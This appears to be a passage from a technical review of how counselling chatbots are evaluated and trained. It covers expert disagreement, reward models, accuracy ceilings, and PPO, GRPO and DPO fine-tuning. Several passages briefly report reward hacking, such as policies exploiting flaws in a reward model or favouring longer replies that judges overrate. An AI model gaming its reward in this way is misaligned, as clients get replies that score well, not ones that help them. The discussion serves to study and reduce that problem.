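Asking experts to compare replies instead of scoring them also helps, because it removes differences in strictness, but it helps little when the replies are close in quality. In *Where do LLMs Fall Short in CBT-Guided Affective Reasoning?* (Sinha, Guttal and colleagues, 2026), eight reviewers read three conversations between a language model and a simulated client. At each turn, the model had written three replies, one for each of three CBT strategies: validating the client's feelings, asking questions that lead the client to examine a belief (Socratic questioning), or offering another perspective. The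 reviewers could keep the model's choice, pick one of the other two replies, or reject all three. Their agreement was close to chance, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.024, 0.099 and 0.123 for the three models.

The study covered only 30 turns, and its reviewers included researchers, students and industry practitioners as well as a clinical psychologist. Even so, it suggests that asking reviewers to compare replies isn't enough to produce agreement. All three replies followed a legitimate strategy, so the reviewers had to decide what the client needed next, which is harder than telling a good reply from a bad one.

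Two experts in *Roleplaying with Structure* disagreed over whether a counselling reply should explore the client's problem or address it directly. They were comparing replies from SQPsychLLM, the counselling model trained in the project, with those of rival models. In one case, a parent complained that their adult daughter wanted more space. SQPsychLLM replied with a question about what being "involved" in the daughter's life meant to the parent. A rival model replied that the daughter had a right to make her own choices, and suggested respecting her wishes. One expert preferred the question, because a therapist should find out what has brought the client in before giving answers. The other preferred the direct reply, because a parent who has trouble respecting boundaries may need to hear plainly that they matter. The second expert would probably have chosen SQPsychLLM's gentler reply if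 they had known more about the client, and thought the ideal answer would combine the two.

The experts seem to have disagreed more about who the client was than about what good counselling is. Psychiatrist B told Jafari and colleagues that a rater has to imagine the person receiving the reply, and that two raters may imagine different people. Giving raters a longer conversation or a client profile might therefore produce more agreement than another hour of training on the scales. In *Roleplaying with Structure*, two therapists who scored whole synthetic sessions reached an ICC of 0.45. That is better than the psychiatrists' result, although the therapists also used a simpler three-point scale.

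Experts often agree more about whether a reply contains a specific behaviour than about whether it is good. Sinha and colleagues' reviewers also rated how strongly each strategy appeared in a reply. For Socratic questioning, alpha was 0.43 with one model, 0.35 with another and only 0.10 with the third. For validation, it was 0.20 or below with all three. It is easier to spot a question than to judge whether a sentence validates a feeling. But in a preliminary study by the same team, experts agreed almost as well on how effective a reply was (alpha 0.39) as on which strategy it used (0.44), so narrow questions don't always raise agreement much.

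Training and detailed instructions can greatly increase agreement. In *Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour* (Badawi, Olatosi and colleagues, 2026), graduate students in clinical programmes looked for 20 attributes, such as whether a reply changed the subject or asked a closed question. They practised on a shared set, discussed their disagreements in a workshop and tried again. The reviewers the team kept matched the labels of three senior experts 78.8% of the time, with an average kappa of 0.65 to 0.67. These figures somewhat overstate agreement, because neighbouring scores could count as a match on six attributes.

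Agreement can be high even on suicide, one of the topics that divided the three psychiatrists most. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), Bentley, Belli and colleagues had clinicians rate 90 simulated conversations on five aspects of safety. Three clinicians rated each conversation and gave identical ratings 75% of the time, with an alpha of 0.77. They used a rubric with 30 specific items, including whether the chatbot asked a clear, direct question about suicidal thoughts when one was needed. They also trained together and received feedback after every 30 conversations. All six clinicians worked for Spring Health, the mental health company that ran the study, so some of their agreement probably reflects a shared way of working. Clinicians elsewhere might reject parts of the rubric.

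OpenAI reports that clinicians agreed 71% to 77% of the time when judging whether ChatGPT's replies in sensitive conversations were desirable, which it describes as "fair" reliability. OpenAI doesn't correct these figures for agreement by chance. With that correction, they would be kappas of 0.42 to 0.54 if half the replies were desirable, but only 0.09 to 0.28 if 80% were.

### Should developers average their experts?

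The usual way to deal with disagreement is to average the scores or take a majority vote. *Roleplaying with Structure* used a majority vote because its experts came from different schools of therapy. The case for doing this rests on three premises:

1. Each reply has a true quality, which the experts are all trying to judge.
2. The experts' errors are independent of one another.
3. There are enough experts for the errors to cancel out.

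If all three conditions hold, averaging works well. For example, if three experts each pick the better of two replies 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority will be right 78% of the time.

Jafari and colleagues reject the premise that each reply has one true quality. They think A and C were applying different, defensible standards about boundaries rather than making errors, and that averaging their scores produces a standard nobody holds. For example, when A gives a reply 4 and C gives it 2, the average is 3, which the rubric describes as a reply with a partial disclaimer that is still a little too directive. Neither psychiatrist thought that was true of the reply, and, as psychiatrist B pointed out, there is no independent test to settle the matter.

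There may still be a right answer where the experts disagree. A and B's outlooks include claims about effects on users that researchers could test, such as whether a cold reply stops people from seeking help. The rubric may also cause some of the disagreement. A score of 2 for boundaries describes a reply that both lacks a disclaimer and strays into diagnosis or treatment. A reply that lacks a disclaimer but sensibly recommends seeing a doctor fits none of the five levels, so A and C had to decide which part of the description mattered more. A clearer rubric would separate the two parts.

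Jafari and colleagues doubt that more discussion would help, because experts who talk for long enough may conform to the group. That risk matters if the aim is to find out what psychiatrists in general think, but it matters less to a developer who has already chosen an approach. Someone building a motivational interviewing counsellor wants raters to apply the standards of motivational interviewing, as MITI coders do, whatever the raters prefer in their own practice.

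Experts' errors are not independent when the experts lean in a consistent direction or share a blind spot. C consistently gave lower scores than A on boundaries, and more ratings from the same two people would not have changed that. Developers can remove a constant difference in strictness by using rankings or by subtracting each rater's average. Shared blind spots are harder to correct. All three psychiatrists trained in the United States and read isolated replies without seeing what happened next. If a certain kind of reply sounds good but puts clients off, every rater may overrate it. Recruiting clinicians with different backgrounds helps with blind spots that come from shared training, but not with those that come from not seeing how clients respond.

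Three experts are often too few. Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores raises the ICC for boundaries only from 0.087 to 0.223. Reaching 0.75 would take an average of about 32 psychiatrists, compared with eight for active listening. A high ICC would only mean that another 32 psychiatrists would give similar averages, and both groups could be wrong. When experts belong to rival schools, a majority vote also depends on who was recruited. If two of the three psychiatrists on a panel put safety first, their view usually wins.

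Averaging can work when experts' errors are random, because training doesn't need a reliable label for every pair. A reward model learns from thousands of pairs, so random errors partly cancel out, and a limited budget may be better spent on labelling many pairs once than a few pairs many times. These errors still limit how accurate the reward model can appear when researchers test it on labels of the same kind. Consistent differences between experts don't cancel out, so if C labels a third of the pairs, a third of the training data will favour explicit disclaimers.

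Averaging is therefore reasonable for skills that clinicians understand similarly, or among clinicians who have agreed on an approach. It is hard to justify for boundaries, where someone has to decide which standard the model should follow.

### Keeping the disagreement

Jafari and colleagues suggest that developers could instead measure agreement separately for each skill and average judgements only where agreement is adequate. Developers could also ask clinicians to state their outlook before they start, and store it with each judgement. A team could then train a model on the judgements of clinicians who share its approach, without discarding the others.

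In jury learning, a model learns to predict how each individual annotator would judge a reply, and the developer then chooses whose predicted judgements count. The developer still has to choose between outlooks, but the choice is explicit and can change without new annotation. A crisis line, for example, could give more weight to clinicians whose outlook suits emergencies. Choosing is harder for a general chatbot, because it may be unclear whether a user is in crisis or just curious.

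If clinicians disagree about how to answer a certain kind of message, the developer could also have the model respond more cautiously to it or pass the conversation to a person. For the parent in *Roleplaying with Structure*, a cautious reply might begin by asking for the information the second expert lacked.

Jafari and colleagues did not test any of these methods, so it is still unknown whether they produce a better counsellor than averaging does. The methods also require developers to record who made each judgement, information that a finished set of preference pairs often omits.

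## Turning rankings into a reward model

Clinicians can tell which of two replies is better, but reinforcement learning requires a score for each reply. Most reward models learn these scores from comparisons using a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It converts the scores of two items into the probability that a judge will prefer the first to the second.

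### The Bradley-Terry model

Suppose two replies have strengths a and b, both positive. The probability that a clinician prefers the first reply is its share of their combined strength:

P = a / (a + b)

A neural network can output negative numbers too, so developers write the strengths as a = e^r and b = e^s, where the scores r and s can be any numbers. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by e^r gives

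P = 1 / (1 + e^(s − r)).

If a reward model gives the reflection a score of 1.2 and the warm reply 0.2, the predicted probability that a clinician prefers the reflection is 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or 73%. Scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would give the same prediction, because only the difference counts. A single score therefore has meaning only relative to a reference point, and Ouyang and colleagues set one by shifting their reward model's scores so that answers written by their labellers averaged zero.

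To train the model, developers need a measure of how bad its predictions are, called the loss. For each pair it is

loss = −ln(predicted probability of the reply that the clinician chose).

If the clinician chose the reflection, the loss is −ln(0.73) = 0.31. If the clinician chose the warm reply, it is −ln(0.27) = 1.31. Training adjusts the model to reduce the average loss, so each pair raises the chosen reply's score relative to the other's. The strength of this effect is 1 minus the predicted probability of the clinician's choice, which is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second. Surprising choices therefore have the most influence, which helps correct the model's mistakes but also gives extra weight to mislabelled pairs.

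The reward model is usually an existing language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number at the end of the reply. Lambert notes that developers commonly train it for only one pass over the data, because more passes can make it overfit, meaning it learns quirks of the training pairs that don't hold elsewhere.

A single ranking doesn't record how strongly a clinician prefers one reply, but the Bradley-Terry model estimates this from how consistently clinicians choose it. If 73% of them pick the reflection over the warm reply, the best-fitting gap between the two rewards is 1. If all of them pick it, the loss keeps falling however large the gap becomes. The model therefore can't distinguish a slight preference that everyone shares from a strong one.

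*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the model's assumptions and warns that real preferences often violate them. One is that preferences don't go round in a circle. Suppose three clinicians rank three replies like this:

| Clinician | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | the reflection | the warm reply | the tips |
| Second | the warm reply | the tips | the reflection |
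| Third | the tips | the reflection | the warm reply |

Two of the three clinicians prefer the reflection to the warm reply, two prefer the warm reply to the tips, and two prefer the tips to the reflection. No set of scores can reproduce these majority preferences. The best fit gives all three replies the same score and predicts 50% for every pair, although each clinician has a clear and consistent view.

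### Scoring a whole ranking

The Plackett-Luce model extends the same idea to rankings of any length. It treats a ranking as a series of choices in which the clinician picks the best reply, then the best of those left, and so on. At each step, the probability of picking a reply is its strength divided by the total strength of the replies left.

Suppose the reflection scores 1.2, the warm reply 0.2, the tips 0 and the lecture −1. The probability that a clinician ranks the reflection first is 0.56. The probability of picking the warm reply from the remaining three is 0.47, and the probability of then picking the tips over the lecture is 0.73. Multiplying these gives the whole ranking a probability of 0.19, compared with 0.04 if all 24 orders were equally likely. With only two replies, the calculation reduces to the Bradley-Terry model.

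Many developers instead split the ranking into six pairs and apply Bradley-Terry to each. Multiplying the six probabilities gives 0.16 rather than 0.19 because it treats the pairs as independent when they aren't. A clinician who ranks the reflection above the warm reply and the warm reply above the tips has also ranked the reflection above the tips. Six independent pairs have 64 possible outcomes, but only 24 of them correspond to a ranking.

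Ouyang and colleagues had labellers rank between four and nine answers at a time. When the team shuffled all the resulting pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass. Each answer in a ranking of nine appears in eight pairs, so the model could train on the same text eight times. The team fixed this by processing all the pairs from one ranking together and averaging their losses. Averaging also stops a ranking of nine, which gives 36 pairs, from counting six times as much as a ranking of four, which gives six.

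Related pairs can also make a test too easy if some pairs from a ranking are used for training and others for testing. Zhang and colleagues avoided this by keeping all pairs from the same client message together and setting aside 3,291 messages for testing.

### Using a behaviour code as a ranking

A scorer can also learn without expert comparisons, from replies whose category is already known. In *PAIR*, Min, Pérez-Rosas and colleagues (2022) assumed that a complex reflection is better than a simple one, and that either is better than no reflection. Two experts in motivational interviewing wrote replies to 318 client statements. Each statement received two complex reflections, one simple reflection and two replies without a reflection. The team also asked crowdworkers for "advice", which added three non-reflections per statement and brought the total to 2,544 replies.

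The scorer gives each reply a number from 0 to 1, and its loss enforces minimum gaps, or margins, between the categories. The gap between a complex reflection and a non-reflection must be twice the gap between neighbouring categories. With an illustrative margin of 0.3, the loss is

max(0, 0.3 − (complex − simple)) + max(0, 0.3 − (simple − none)) + max(0, 0.6 − (complex − none)).

If the three replies score 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1, the simple reflection's score is too close to the complex one's, and the loss is 0.1. Lowering the simple reflection's score to 0.5 would bring the loss to zero, and these replies would no longer affect training, whereas a Bradley-Terry loss would keep pushing their scores apart.

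Unlike rankings, the margins specify how strongly one response should be preferred to another, but they come from the designers' assumption, not from expert comparisons. The assumed order also overrates complex reflections that dwell on sustain talk, so the scorer does too.

The early version also tended to ignore what the client had said, so a well-phrased reflection could score highly as a reply to the wrong client. Min and colleagues therefore paired reflections with other clients' statements and trained the scorer to treat these mismatched pairs as non-reflections. They measured the results with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated.

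| Test | Without mismatched training examples | With them |
|---|---|---|
| Replies to the right client only | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| Mismatched replies added | 0.45 | 0.59 |

The extra training made the scorer's ratings depend more on the client but made it worse at its main task. When the replies were to the right client, it ranked a top-quality reply first in 64% of cases, down from 93%. One possible reason is that some reflections are general enough to suit several clients, so the scorer learned to mark down replies that were fine.

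The team then had 30 graduate students practise reflections with the scorer, and an instructor labelled the 2,999 replies they wrote. The scorer put 91% of the replies in the right category, but 85% were complex reflections, so labelling every reply "complex" would have been right 85% of the time. The scorer correctly identified 54 of the 79 non-reflections.

Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Empathy-R1*, also trained a scorer without rankings, for replies to long posts on Chinese counselling sites. It converts the post and the reply into vectors and measures how similar they are. Training raises the similarity for replies from professional counsellors and lowers it for generic sentences, replies with the wrong emotion and replies from elsewhere in the training data. Because many of these bad examples are off topic, the scorer may mainly learn relevance. The tips are relevant to a client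 who can't sleep, so they could score well. Yao and colleagues also turned the score into a pass or fail for training, which removes any order among replies that pass.

### One score, several scores or a written judgement

A single score is convenient for training, but it hides how much each quality contributed. If clinicians worry that a model is warm but unsafe, its developer can't give safety more weight without retraining the reward model.

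Beikzadeh and colleagues trained a separate reward model for each of six criteria: empathy, safety, active listening, self-motivated change, trust and patient autonomy. A developer can then see, for example, that a warm reply scores well on empathy but poorly on self-motivated change. The developer can also change the weights on the criteria later without collecting new labels.

*MOCC-R1* (2026), a project on training counselling models, combines four scores and uses safety as a gate, so a reply that fails on safety gets no reward. With a weighted sum, enough empathy could make up for a dangerous suggestion. A gate makes more sense for safety, provided the safety judgement is reliable. If it isn't, one false alarm could take away the whole reward for a good reply about suicide or drug use.

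A generative reward model writes an assessment before it gives a score or picks a reply. One example is the evaluator in *MentalHospital*, which learns from clinicians' choices between written evaluations. A clinician can read the assessment and spot a misunderstanding of the client, and a developer can change the criteria by editing the instructions. However, writing an assessment of every reply takes far more computing than producing one number, and the stated reasons may not have determined the verdict. *MOCC-R1* has a similar caveat about its counsellor model, which writes a plan before each reply. A judge checks that the reply carries out the plan, but a match doesn't prove that the plan caused the reply.

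### Accuracy on unseen pairs

The usual test of a reward model is its accuracy on preference pairs it didn't train on. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) defines accuracy as the share of pairs in which the chosen reply scores higher, with ties counting as half, so guessing gives 50%.

| Reward model | Source of the test labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, two models trained on PsyCoPref | GPT-4o | 98.1% and 97.8% |
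| Three general reward models | GPT-4o | 57.9%, 69.2% and 87.3% |
| Four language models prompted to pick the better reply | GPT-4o | 78.0% to 88.2% |
| Beikzadeh and colleagues, one model per criterion | GPT-5 playing patients | 81% to 93% |
| Baldo and colleagues, Sword Health's model | clinical psychologists' annotations | 78.5% |
| Ouyang and colleagues, general chat | contractors | 72.4% |

The general reward models and the prompted models were given the same PsyCoPref test as Zhang and colleagues' own models. The results show that a model that does well in general chat doesn't necessarily judge counselling replies well, at least when GPT-4o's judgements are the standard. Training on counselling data clearly helped, since the same two base models reached only about 82% when Zhang and colleagues trained them on a general preference dataset.

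The prompted models were at a disadvantage, though, because their prompt only asked which reply was better. It didn't include the seven principles GPT-4o was given or ask the models to reason first. The models also date from 2024, so their results are weak evidence of what a current model could do with proper instructions.

The PsyCoPref models' score of 98% doesn't show that they are better than Sword Health's, at 78.5%. GPT-4o labelled both the training pairs and the test pairs, so a model can score well by learning patterns in GPT-4o's labels, whether or not those patterns reflect good counselling. The training pairs already left out close calls, and the test pairs were easier still because Zhang and colleagues used only the highest- and lowest-scoring replies to each message.

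Their therapist check allows a rough estimate of how often the PsyCoPref models would match a therapist's choices. The two therapists agreed with GPT-4o's labels 88.5% of the time on average, and the models agreed with those labels about 98% of the time. If the pairs in both tests were similar, a model would agree with a therapist between 86% and 91% of the time, depending on how often the model and therapist disagree with GPT-4o on the same pairs.

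The results from Beikzadeh and colleagues also come from easy pairs, the best and worst of five replies, and the team chose its training settings using the same validation pairs. Clinicians' judgements were much harder to predict. When several clinicians compared the trained counsellor's replies with the original model's, each matched the majority of the others on only 65.5% of overall preferences and 80% of safety judgements. These figures aren't directly comparable with the reward models' accuracy because the clinicians judged different replies.

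Accuracy also ignores how far apart two scores are. A reward model that puts the reflection 0.01 above the tips gets the same credit as one that puts it 5 points above, but the two could train a policy very differently. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends also checking calibration and later behaviour. A model is well calibrated if, among pairs where it gives one reply a 73% chance of being preferred, judges choose that reply about 73% of the time. The predictions of Zhang and colleagues' models were off by about 5 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the worst general model. But calibration was measured against GPT-4o's judgements, so it has the same limits as the accuracy figures.

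### The ceiling that disagreement sets

No reward model can perfectly predict experts who disagree with one another. To see how high it could get, suppose each expert gives the label that most experts would give with probability q, independently of the others. Two experts agree if both give that label or if neither does:

agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

Solving for q gives

q = (1 + √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2.

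The best possible model always predicts the majority label, so it matches a single expert's label with probability q. The two PsyCoPref therapists agreed 87% of the time, which implies a q of about 0.93. If two experts agree 70% of the time, q is about 0.82. An accuracy of 98% on labels from either pair of experts would suggest a problem with the test. A model can reach 98% on PsyCoPref because one machine produced all the labels, applying the same instructions each time.

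The ceiling on a reward model's accuracy is higher than the rate at which experts agree, because a second expert sometimes departs from the majority view and the best possible model never does. Ouyang and colleagues found that their labellers agreed 72.6% of the time, which implies a ceiling of about 84%. Their reward model predicted a labeller's choices 72.4% of the time, about as well as another labeller would but still below that ceiling.

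The ceiling for Sword Health's model is unknown because Baldo and colleagues don't report how often their psychologists agreed. If they agreed 66% of the time, 78.5% would be about as high as any model could score. If they agreed as often as the PsyCoPref therapists, a better model could score more than 14 points higher. Testing against the majority vote of several experts would raise the ceiling, from 82% to 91% with three experts and a q of 0.82.

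These figures assume that the experts' departures from the majority are independent and equally likely on every pair. That fails when some pairs are much harder than others. If experts always agree on 74% of pairs and choose at random on the other 26%, they still agree 87% of the time, since half their random choices match, but the best possible model also gets only 87%. Depending on how difficulty varies across pairs, 87% agreement is compatible with a ceiling anywhere from 87% to 93%, and 70% agreement with one from 70% to 82%, and the formula gives the top of each range.

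Independence also fails when experts share a blind spot. A reward model could learn the blind spot and predict those experts well, but it would do worse with therapists trained elsewhere. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early OpenAI paper on RLHF, called it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same labellers who had trained it, because success might only show that the model had fitted their quirks. Ouyang and colleagues checked for this by training on four groups of labellers and testing on a fifth. Accuracy was 72.4% for the labellers used in training and 69.6% for the new group. That small drop is reassuring for general chat, but clinicians from rival schools of therapy may differ more than contractors who follow the same instructions.

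### Replies unlike those the experts saw

Held-out pairs usually come from the same source as the training pairs, so they test a reward model on familiar kinds of reply, but training a policy can produce unfamiliar ones. For example, a fifth reply to the client who drinks to sleep might consist of six complex reflections in a row, each guessing at a deeper feeling. A clinician would probably find it exhausting. If nobody ranked anything like it, the reward model has to extrapolate, and may score it very highly because each sentence resembles text that clinicians preferred. This error wouldn't change the model's accuracy on held-out pairs.

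Zhang and colleagues provide some evidence of how much a reward model's accuracy can fall on unfamiliar material. They trained three versions of the same base model, one on 10,000 pairs from PsyCoPref, one on 10,000 general pairs, and one on 5,000 of each. They then tested all three on counselling pairs and on RewardBench, a general test for reward models.

| Training pairs | PsyCoPref test | RewardBench |
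|---|---|---|
| Counselling only | 96.3% | 74.5% |
| General only | 85.5% | 88.8% |
| Half of each | 95.8% | 89.6% |

The counselling-only model lost more than 20 points on general material, and mixing the data almost entirely fixed this with little downside. A counselling policy probably won't start writing computer code, but it could drift into other styles missing from the rankings. More varied training data helps only if developers can anticipate those styles.

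Developers can also write test cases for particular weaknesses. Min, Pérez-Rosas and colleagues did this in *Evaluating Language Models for Assessing Counselor Reflections* before giving their scorer to students. When they put typical openings such as "it sounds like" in front of replies that contained no reflection, the scorer wrongly gave a high score in only 3% of 315 cases. Its error rate on long non-reflections was 2%. But typing errors and changes of punctuation, which shouldn't matter, altered the score too much in 16% of cases. The scorer also gave only 0.21 to a reply that recognised that a parent both wanted to improve their children's diet and enjoyed baking for them.

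Such tests are worthwhile, but they cover only weaknesses someone has thought of. Baldo and colleagues retrained their reward model with extra pairs aimed at flaws a policy had already exploited. Accuracy on their test set rose only from 78.48% to 78.61%, and a policy trained on the new model exploited mostly different flaws.

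## Optimising the counsellor model

A reward model is reliable only for replies like those it was trained on, so developers who train a policy to score well on it usually also penalise the policy for diverging from the initial model.

### Reward minus a penalty

For each client message, training tries to maximise

average reward − β × distance from the starting model.

The distance is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of ln(policy's probability of a reply ÷ starting model's probability of the same reply) over the replies the policy writes. It is zero if the two models behave identically. The weight β (beta) sets how heavily the policy is penalised for differing from the starting model.

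Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the exact solution:

new probability = starting probability × e^(reward / β) ÷ Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

The reflection has a reward of 1.2 and the warm reply has a reward of 0.2. If the starting model writes only these two, equally often, and β is 0.5, training multiplies the odds of the reflection by e^(1/0.5), or about 7.4. The policy then writes the reflection 88% of the time. With a β of 0.05, training multiplies the odds by e^20, and the policy writes the reflection nearly 100% of the time.

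At a β of 0.5, the best policy still writes the worse reply 12% of the time. The table shows why, with a reward of 0 for the warm reply and 1 for the reflection.

| Chance of the reflection | Average reward | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 88% | 0.88 | 0.16 | 0.72 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.65 |

Going from 88% to 100% earns another 0.12 in reward but costs 0.19 in penalty.

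Real models rarely start out even. A general chat model might offer the tips far more often than the reflection. With invented starting probabilities, and the rewards used earlier for all four replies, the formula gives these results:

| Reply | Reward | Start | β = 0.5 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reflection | 1.2 | 5% | 34% | 93% | nearly 100% |
| The warm reply | 0.2 | 30% | 28% | 4% | nearly 0% |
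| The tips | 0 | 60% | 37% | 3% | nearly 0% |
| The lecture | −1 | 5% | 0.4% | nearly 0% | nearly 0% |

At a β of 0.5 the lecture almost disappears, but the tips are still the most common reply. A developer who wants replies that the starting model seldom writes needs either a lower β or a better starting model, such as one already trained on good counselling transcripts. A lower β also magnifies the reward model's mistakes, which makes reward hacking more likely. If the reward model scores a reply 1 point too high, the odds of that reply rise about sevenfold at a β of 0.5 and about 150-fold at 0.2.

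### PPO and GRPO

Nobody can apply the formula directly, because calculating Z would mean scoring every possible reply. Reinforcement learning approximates the solution by sampling replies and adjusting the policy a little at a time.

The usual algorithm in early RLHF was proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The policy writes a reply, the reward model scores it, and another network, the value model, predicts that score. The advantage is the actual score minus the predicted one. Training makes the words in the reply more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. PPO also limits how much each update changes these probabilities. With a limit of 20%, raising a word's probability from 10% to 12% improves the training objective, but raising it further adds nothing.

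The value model is a burden. According to *DeepSeekMath* (2024), it is typically about as large as the policy, and it is hard to train because the reward usually arrives only at the last word. That paper introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which does without a value model. The policy writes several replies to the same context, and training compares each one with the rest of the group:

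advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation.

If the group consists of the four replies to the client who drinks to sleep, the average reward is 0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.78. The reflection gets an advantage of 1.41, the warm reply 0.13, the tips −0.13 and the lecture −1.41. Training therefore slightly encourages the warm reply, only because the others in the group were worse on average. Larger groups give a steadier comparison, and Lambert notes that developers often sample far more replies per prompt with GRPO than with PPO. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 replies to each maths problem.

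Dividing by the standard deviation can magnify small differences in reward between counselling replies. Four almost identical replies with rewards of 1.21, 1.20, 1.20 and 1.19 get advantages of 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. The best and worst move the policy as strongly as the reflection and the lecture did, although a gap of 0.02 is probably noise. As a policy improves and its replies become more alike, more of its training may depend on distinctions that clinicians wouldn't agree on.

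Even so, GRPO has improved experts' ratings. In *TherapyGym*, a model with 4 billion parameters talked to simulated patients, and a judge model scored each ten-turn conversation on nine CBT skills. After training, experts' ratings of those skills, rescaled to 0–1, rose from 0.15 to 0.57, and their ratings of agenda-setting rose from 0.04 to 0.48. The rate of safety violations fell from 0.38 to 0.20, although the penalty was mild. Each kind of violation, such as failing to address a crisis, lowered the reward by 0.1, as much as a 0.6-point drop on one skill's 0–6 scale.

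Safety doesn't always improve with skill. In *PsychePass*, Chen, Wan and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train an 8-billion-parameter model, with a reward model trained on a judge model's comparisons. With 100 new simulated clients, the trained model won 59.5% of its contests against the original and lost 26%. It improved on nine of 12 dimensions, including empathy, but got worse on crises, suggestions and ethics. The researchers point out that general models tend to give direct advice, and that counselling training may reduce this tendency. That is a fair defence of the lower suggestions score, but a client in a crisis often needs direct advice.

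### DPO and fresh replies

DPO comes from solving the same formula for the reward:

reward = β × ln(new probability ÷ starting probability) + β × ln Z.

Z is the same for every reply to a given message, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from another. The Bradley-Terry model needs only that difference. Rafailov and colleagues could therefore put the policy's own probabilities into the loss for a reward model:

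loss = −ln(1 / (1 + e^(−m))),

where m = β × [ln(new ÷ starting probability of the chosen reply) − ln(new ÷ starting probability of the rejected reply)].

Before training, the policy and the starting model are the same, so m is 0 and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the reflection and halves the probability of the tips, the loss falls to 0.41 with a β of 0.5. Training gives the most weight to pairs that the policy still ranks in the wrong order. In tests on models with up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO did at least as well as PPO.

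The loss depends only on how the probabilities of the two replies change relative to each other. If the reflection becomes half as likely and the tips an eighth as likely, the loss is again 0.41. The lost probability has to go to other replies, which may be ones that no judge has ever compared. PPO and GRPO would at least score such replies when the policy generated them, whereas DPO on a fixed set of pairs never does.

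A common remedy is to repeat DPO on fresh replies. The current policy writes several replies to each message, a reward model or another judge picks a better and a worse one, and the policy trains on the new pairs. The developer then repeats this with the updated policy. This brings back much of the work that DPO was meant to avoid, since a person or a model has to judge every new batch.

How much a further round of training helps depends on what it adds. Kim and colleagues trained their writing assistant with DPO twice, adding the crowdworkers' preferences the second time. The second round improved the assistant modestly, though it then scored slightly above a GPT model on empathy (4.41 against 4.34).

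### An 8-billion-parameter counsellor against GPT-4o

Zhang and colleagues used PsyCoPref, their set of machine-labelled counselling pairs, to train an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, then compared its replies with GPT-4o's.

| Version of the 8-billion-parameter model | Win rate against GPT-4o |
|---|---|
| Before preference training | 29% |
| After DPO on the fixed pairs | 73% |
| After repeated DPO on fresh replies | 87% |
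| Repeated DPO, with replies matched for length | 77% |

Longer replies seem to account for about 10 points of the 87% win rate. Correcting for length matters because judges often favour longer replies, and a counsellor who talks more isn't necessarily counselling better. The corrected win rate of 77% is still a large improvement on 29%.

Training on the fixed pairs also helped only up to a point, with the win rate rising and then falling. One likely reason is that the pairs contain replies from a pool of other models. At first these usefully show the policy what to prefer, but they don't cover the mistakes it starts making as it changes. Fresh replies from the policy do cover those mistakes, as long as the judge detects them.

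In this experiment, GPT-4o labelled the training data, wrote the responses that the trained model's were compared with, and judged the comparison. If GPT-4o rates its own writing more highly, that would have counted against the trained model. The more serious problem, as with the reward models trained on PsyCoPref, is that the policy learned to produce responses that GPT-4o rates highly, which may not be the ones clinicians would prefer.

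### Against newer models

GPT-4o dates from 2024, so beating it is weak evidence that a specialised counsellor is worth training now. No published test appears to compare Zhang and colleagues' model with current general models, but other specialised models have been compared with newer models than GPT-4o.

Chen, Wan and colleagues entered six counselling models and six general ones in a tournament. Each model held sessions of 40 to 50 turns with 100 simulated clients, and DeepSeek-R1 judged the results. All six general models ranked above all six counselling models. GPT-5.2 won 82% of its contests, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each won about 75%, and PsyLLM, the best counselling model, won 46%. PsyLLM beat GPT-5.2 on empathy but was much weaker at remembering what the client had said and moving the session forward.

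The researchers attribute this result to the specialised models' limited reasoning, knowledge and ability to follow instructions. If they are right, the result mainly reflects the base models used, and preference training might still improve a stronger one. The ranking also seems sound for models that differ widely in quality. When a strong model was compared with a weak one, two experienced counsellors almost always agreed with the judge, with kappas of 0.96 and 1.00. When both models were strong, those kappas fell to about 0.57, although the counsellors' agreement with each other was still 0.85.

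A newer result favours specialisation, but mostly for reasons other than preference training. *PsyEvo* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a counselling agent built on Qwen3-32B that remembers each client, learns which counselling skills suit them, and chooses between several drafts of every reply. The agent also updates itself using Qwen3-32B's own preferences between those drafts.

| System | Overall score |
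|---|---|
| The full agent | 7.684 |
| The agent with ordinary DPO for its updates | 7.538 |
| The agent without preference updates | 7.513 |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 7.363 |
| Qwen3-32B alone | 7.028 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 6.839 |

The agent would have beaten both newer general models without any preference updates. With everything else in place, the updates added 0.17 points, and ordinary DPO added less than 0.03. The clients were simulated and the judge was another language model, Gemini-3-Flash, so the small differences are less reliable than the rankings at the top and bottom. Memory, drafting and a good prompt are serious alternatives to more training for a developer who already has a capable model.

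### Training for empathy and safety together

Counselling involves several goals, and training a model for one can fail to improve another. Beikzadeh and colleagues measured this with Mistral-7B, an older open model. Most people in their survey had ranked empathy first. The ranking didn't include safety, but the researchers treated it as essential. They trained the model in five ways and compared the results with the original Mistral and GPT-4o.

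| Training method | Empathy | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating the replies ranked best for empathy | 20.9% | 44.8% |
| DPO on empathy alone | 93.6% | 47.8% |
| Merging separate empathy and safety models | 52.5% | 58.4% |
| DPO with a combined loss | 70.8% | 62.7% |
| Multi-objective DPO | 77.6% | 62.6% |

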